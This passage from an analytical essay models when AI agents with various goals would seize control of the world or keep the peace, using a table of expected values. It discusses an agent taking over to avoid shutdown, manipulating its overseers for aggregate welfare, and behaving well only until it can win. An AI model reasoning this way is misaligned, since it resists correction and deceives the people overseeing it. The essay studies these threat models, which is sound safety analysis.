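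| **Unlimited and indifferent** | 40 | 100 | 0 | 85 | Seize control |
| **Satiable and indifferent** | 95 | 100 | 0 | 85 | Keep the peace |
| **Slightly caring** | 41 | 101 | 1 | 86 | Seize control, spare people |
| **Human welfare, without free choice** | 70 | 100 | 60 | 91 | Seize control |
| **Human welfare, with free choice** | 70 | 60 | 60 | 55 | Keep the peace |
| **Knowledge-seeking** | 50 | 100 | 0 | 85 | Seize control |

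With these numbers, an agent that wants as many batteries as possible and is indifferent to people stays peaceful until its chance of winning a fight passes 45%. People might live very well until then, but the agent's good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it would act afterwards.

**Satiable and indifferent.** An agent that only wants to double battery production has little to gain from conquest. It might buy some lithium and otherwise ignore people, who would keep most of the planet. But if it expected a 20% chance that people would shut it down before it finished, the value of peace would fall from 95 to 76, and it would do better to seize control. A frightened government trying to prevent an attack could therefore provoke one by making a shutdown seem more likely.

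If an AI wanted few resources, its developer might also build another. Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI essay that if OpenAI's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that keep working on hard problems, so commercial pressure favours agents that are harder to satisfy.

Suppose an agent cares slightly about people, so that its goal gives it one extra point if humans survive. That point hardly affects its decision to seize control, but it matters a great deal to whether the agent spares people afterwards. It would spare them if doing so lowered the rest of its score by less than one point, as might be the case once it could expand into space. They would live where and how the agent found convenient.

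An agent that cares slightly about people might also value the wrong things about them. *The Veto Variable* gives the example of a goal based on counting smiles, which an agent could satisfy without any people. An agent might value human faces, conversation or contentment and keep whatever produced these with the fewest resources, and people kept in that form could be worse off than if the agent had ignored them.

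**An agent centred on human welfare** has the best reason to look after people. It would presumably cure diseases, prevent wars and share what it produced. If its goal required people to exist and do well, it couldn't achieve that goal by exterminating them. The goal "minimise human suffering" doesn't require this, because exterminating people would also end their suffering.

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, proposed in 2025 that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He observed that a mother and her baby are the one familiar case of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one control it. The idea is appealing because it doesn't rely on people staying stronger than AI or useful to it. But nobody knows how to train such an instinct reliably, and a baby's control over its mother is limited. It can make her get up at night, but she still makes most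 of the decisions about its life, including when it goes to bed.

A caring agent might therefore decide that people run their affairs badly. In the table, an agent that counts only health, comfort and happiness expects to raise human welfare from 70 to 100 by taking over. It also loses less than an indifferent agent if it fails, because the people it cares about are still there. The result changes if, by the agent's measure, people are much worse off when they lose control of their own lives.

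*The Veto Variable* explains why such a measure might leave the loss out. If 10,000 people oversaw an agent that serves eight billion, and manipulation destroyed all the overseers' welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 800,000. For an agent that simply adds up welfare, a small improvement for everyone else would outweigh that loss. The paper compares the outcome to Alexis de Tocqueville's fear of a mild, provident government that would keep its citizens in "perpetual childhood".

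Designers could forbid manipulation, whatever the benefit. Or they could count loss of control as a harm to everyone the agent governs, so that deceiving 10,000 people would harm all eight billion. In theory, either would remove the incentive to manipulate people, but training would still have to make the agent care about the rule or the harm as designers intended. An agent that was unsure what people wanted would have another reason to leave them in charge, because it could learn from their objections when it was wrong.

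Respecting people's choices would also leave them free to start wars, refuse vaccines and build a less considerate superintelligence. An agent that cared about both welfare and freedom would have to decide when to intervene, which people already disagree about.

**Knowledge-seeking.** Elon Musk argued in 2023 that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. Stock likewise suggests that curiosity about its makers might keep a superintelligence from getting rid of them. Such an agent might preserve languages, wild animals and whole cities for study, and share many discoveries.

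But it could study things other than people. It might learn more from a particle accelerator the size of a country, or from computers that covered the farmland, and it could want knowledge without limit, as another agent might want batteries. It could also keep a complete record of people instead of keeping them alive.

Even if it found people fascinating, it might not treat them kindly, just as biologists experiment on the mice that interest them. An agent that wanted to understand epidemics or grief would learn faster from controlled experiments than from waiting for them to happen. It would have a reason to leave people free only if it wanted to know what free people do, since captivity would spoil the results. In that case, if victory was worth only 55 to it, seizing control would be worth 44.5 and peace would still be worth 50, so it would choose peace. People's freedom would then depend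 on the agent's research, and they might lose it when the agent had its answer.
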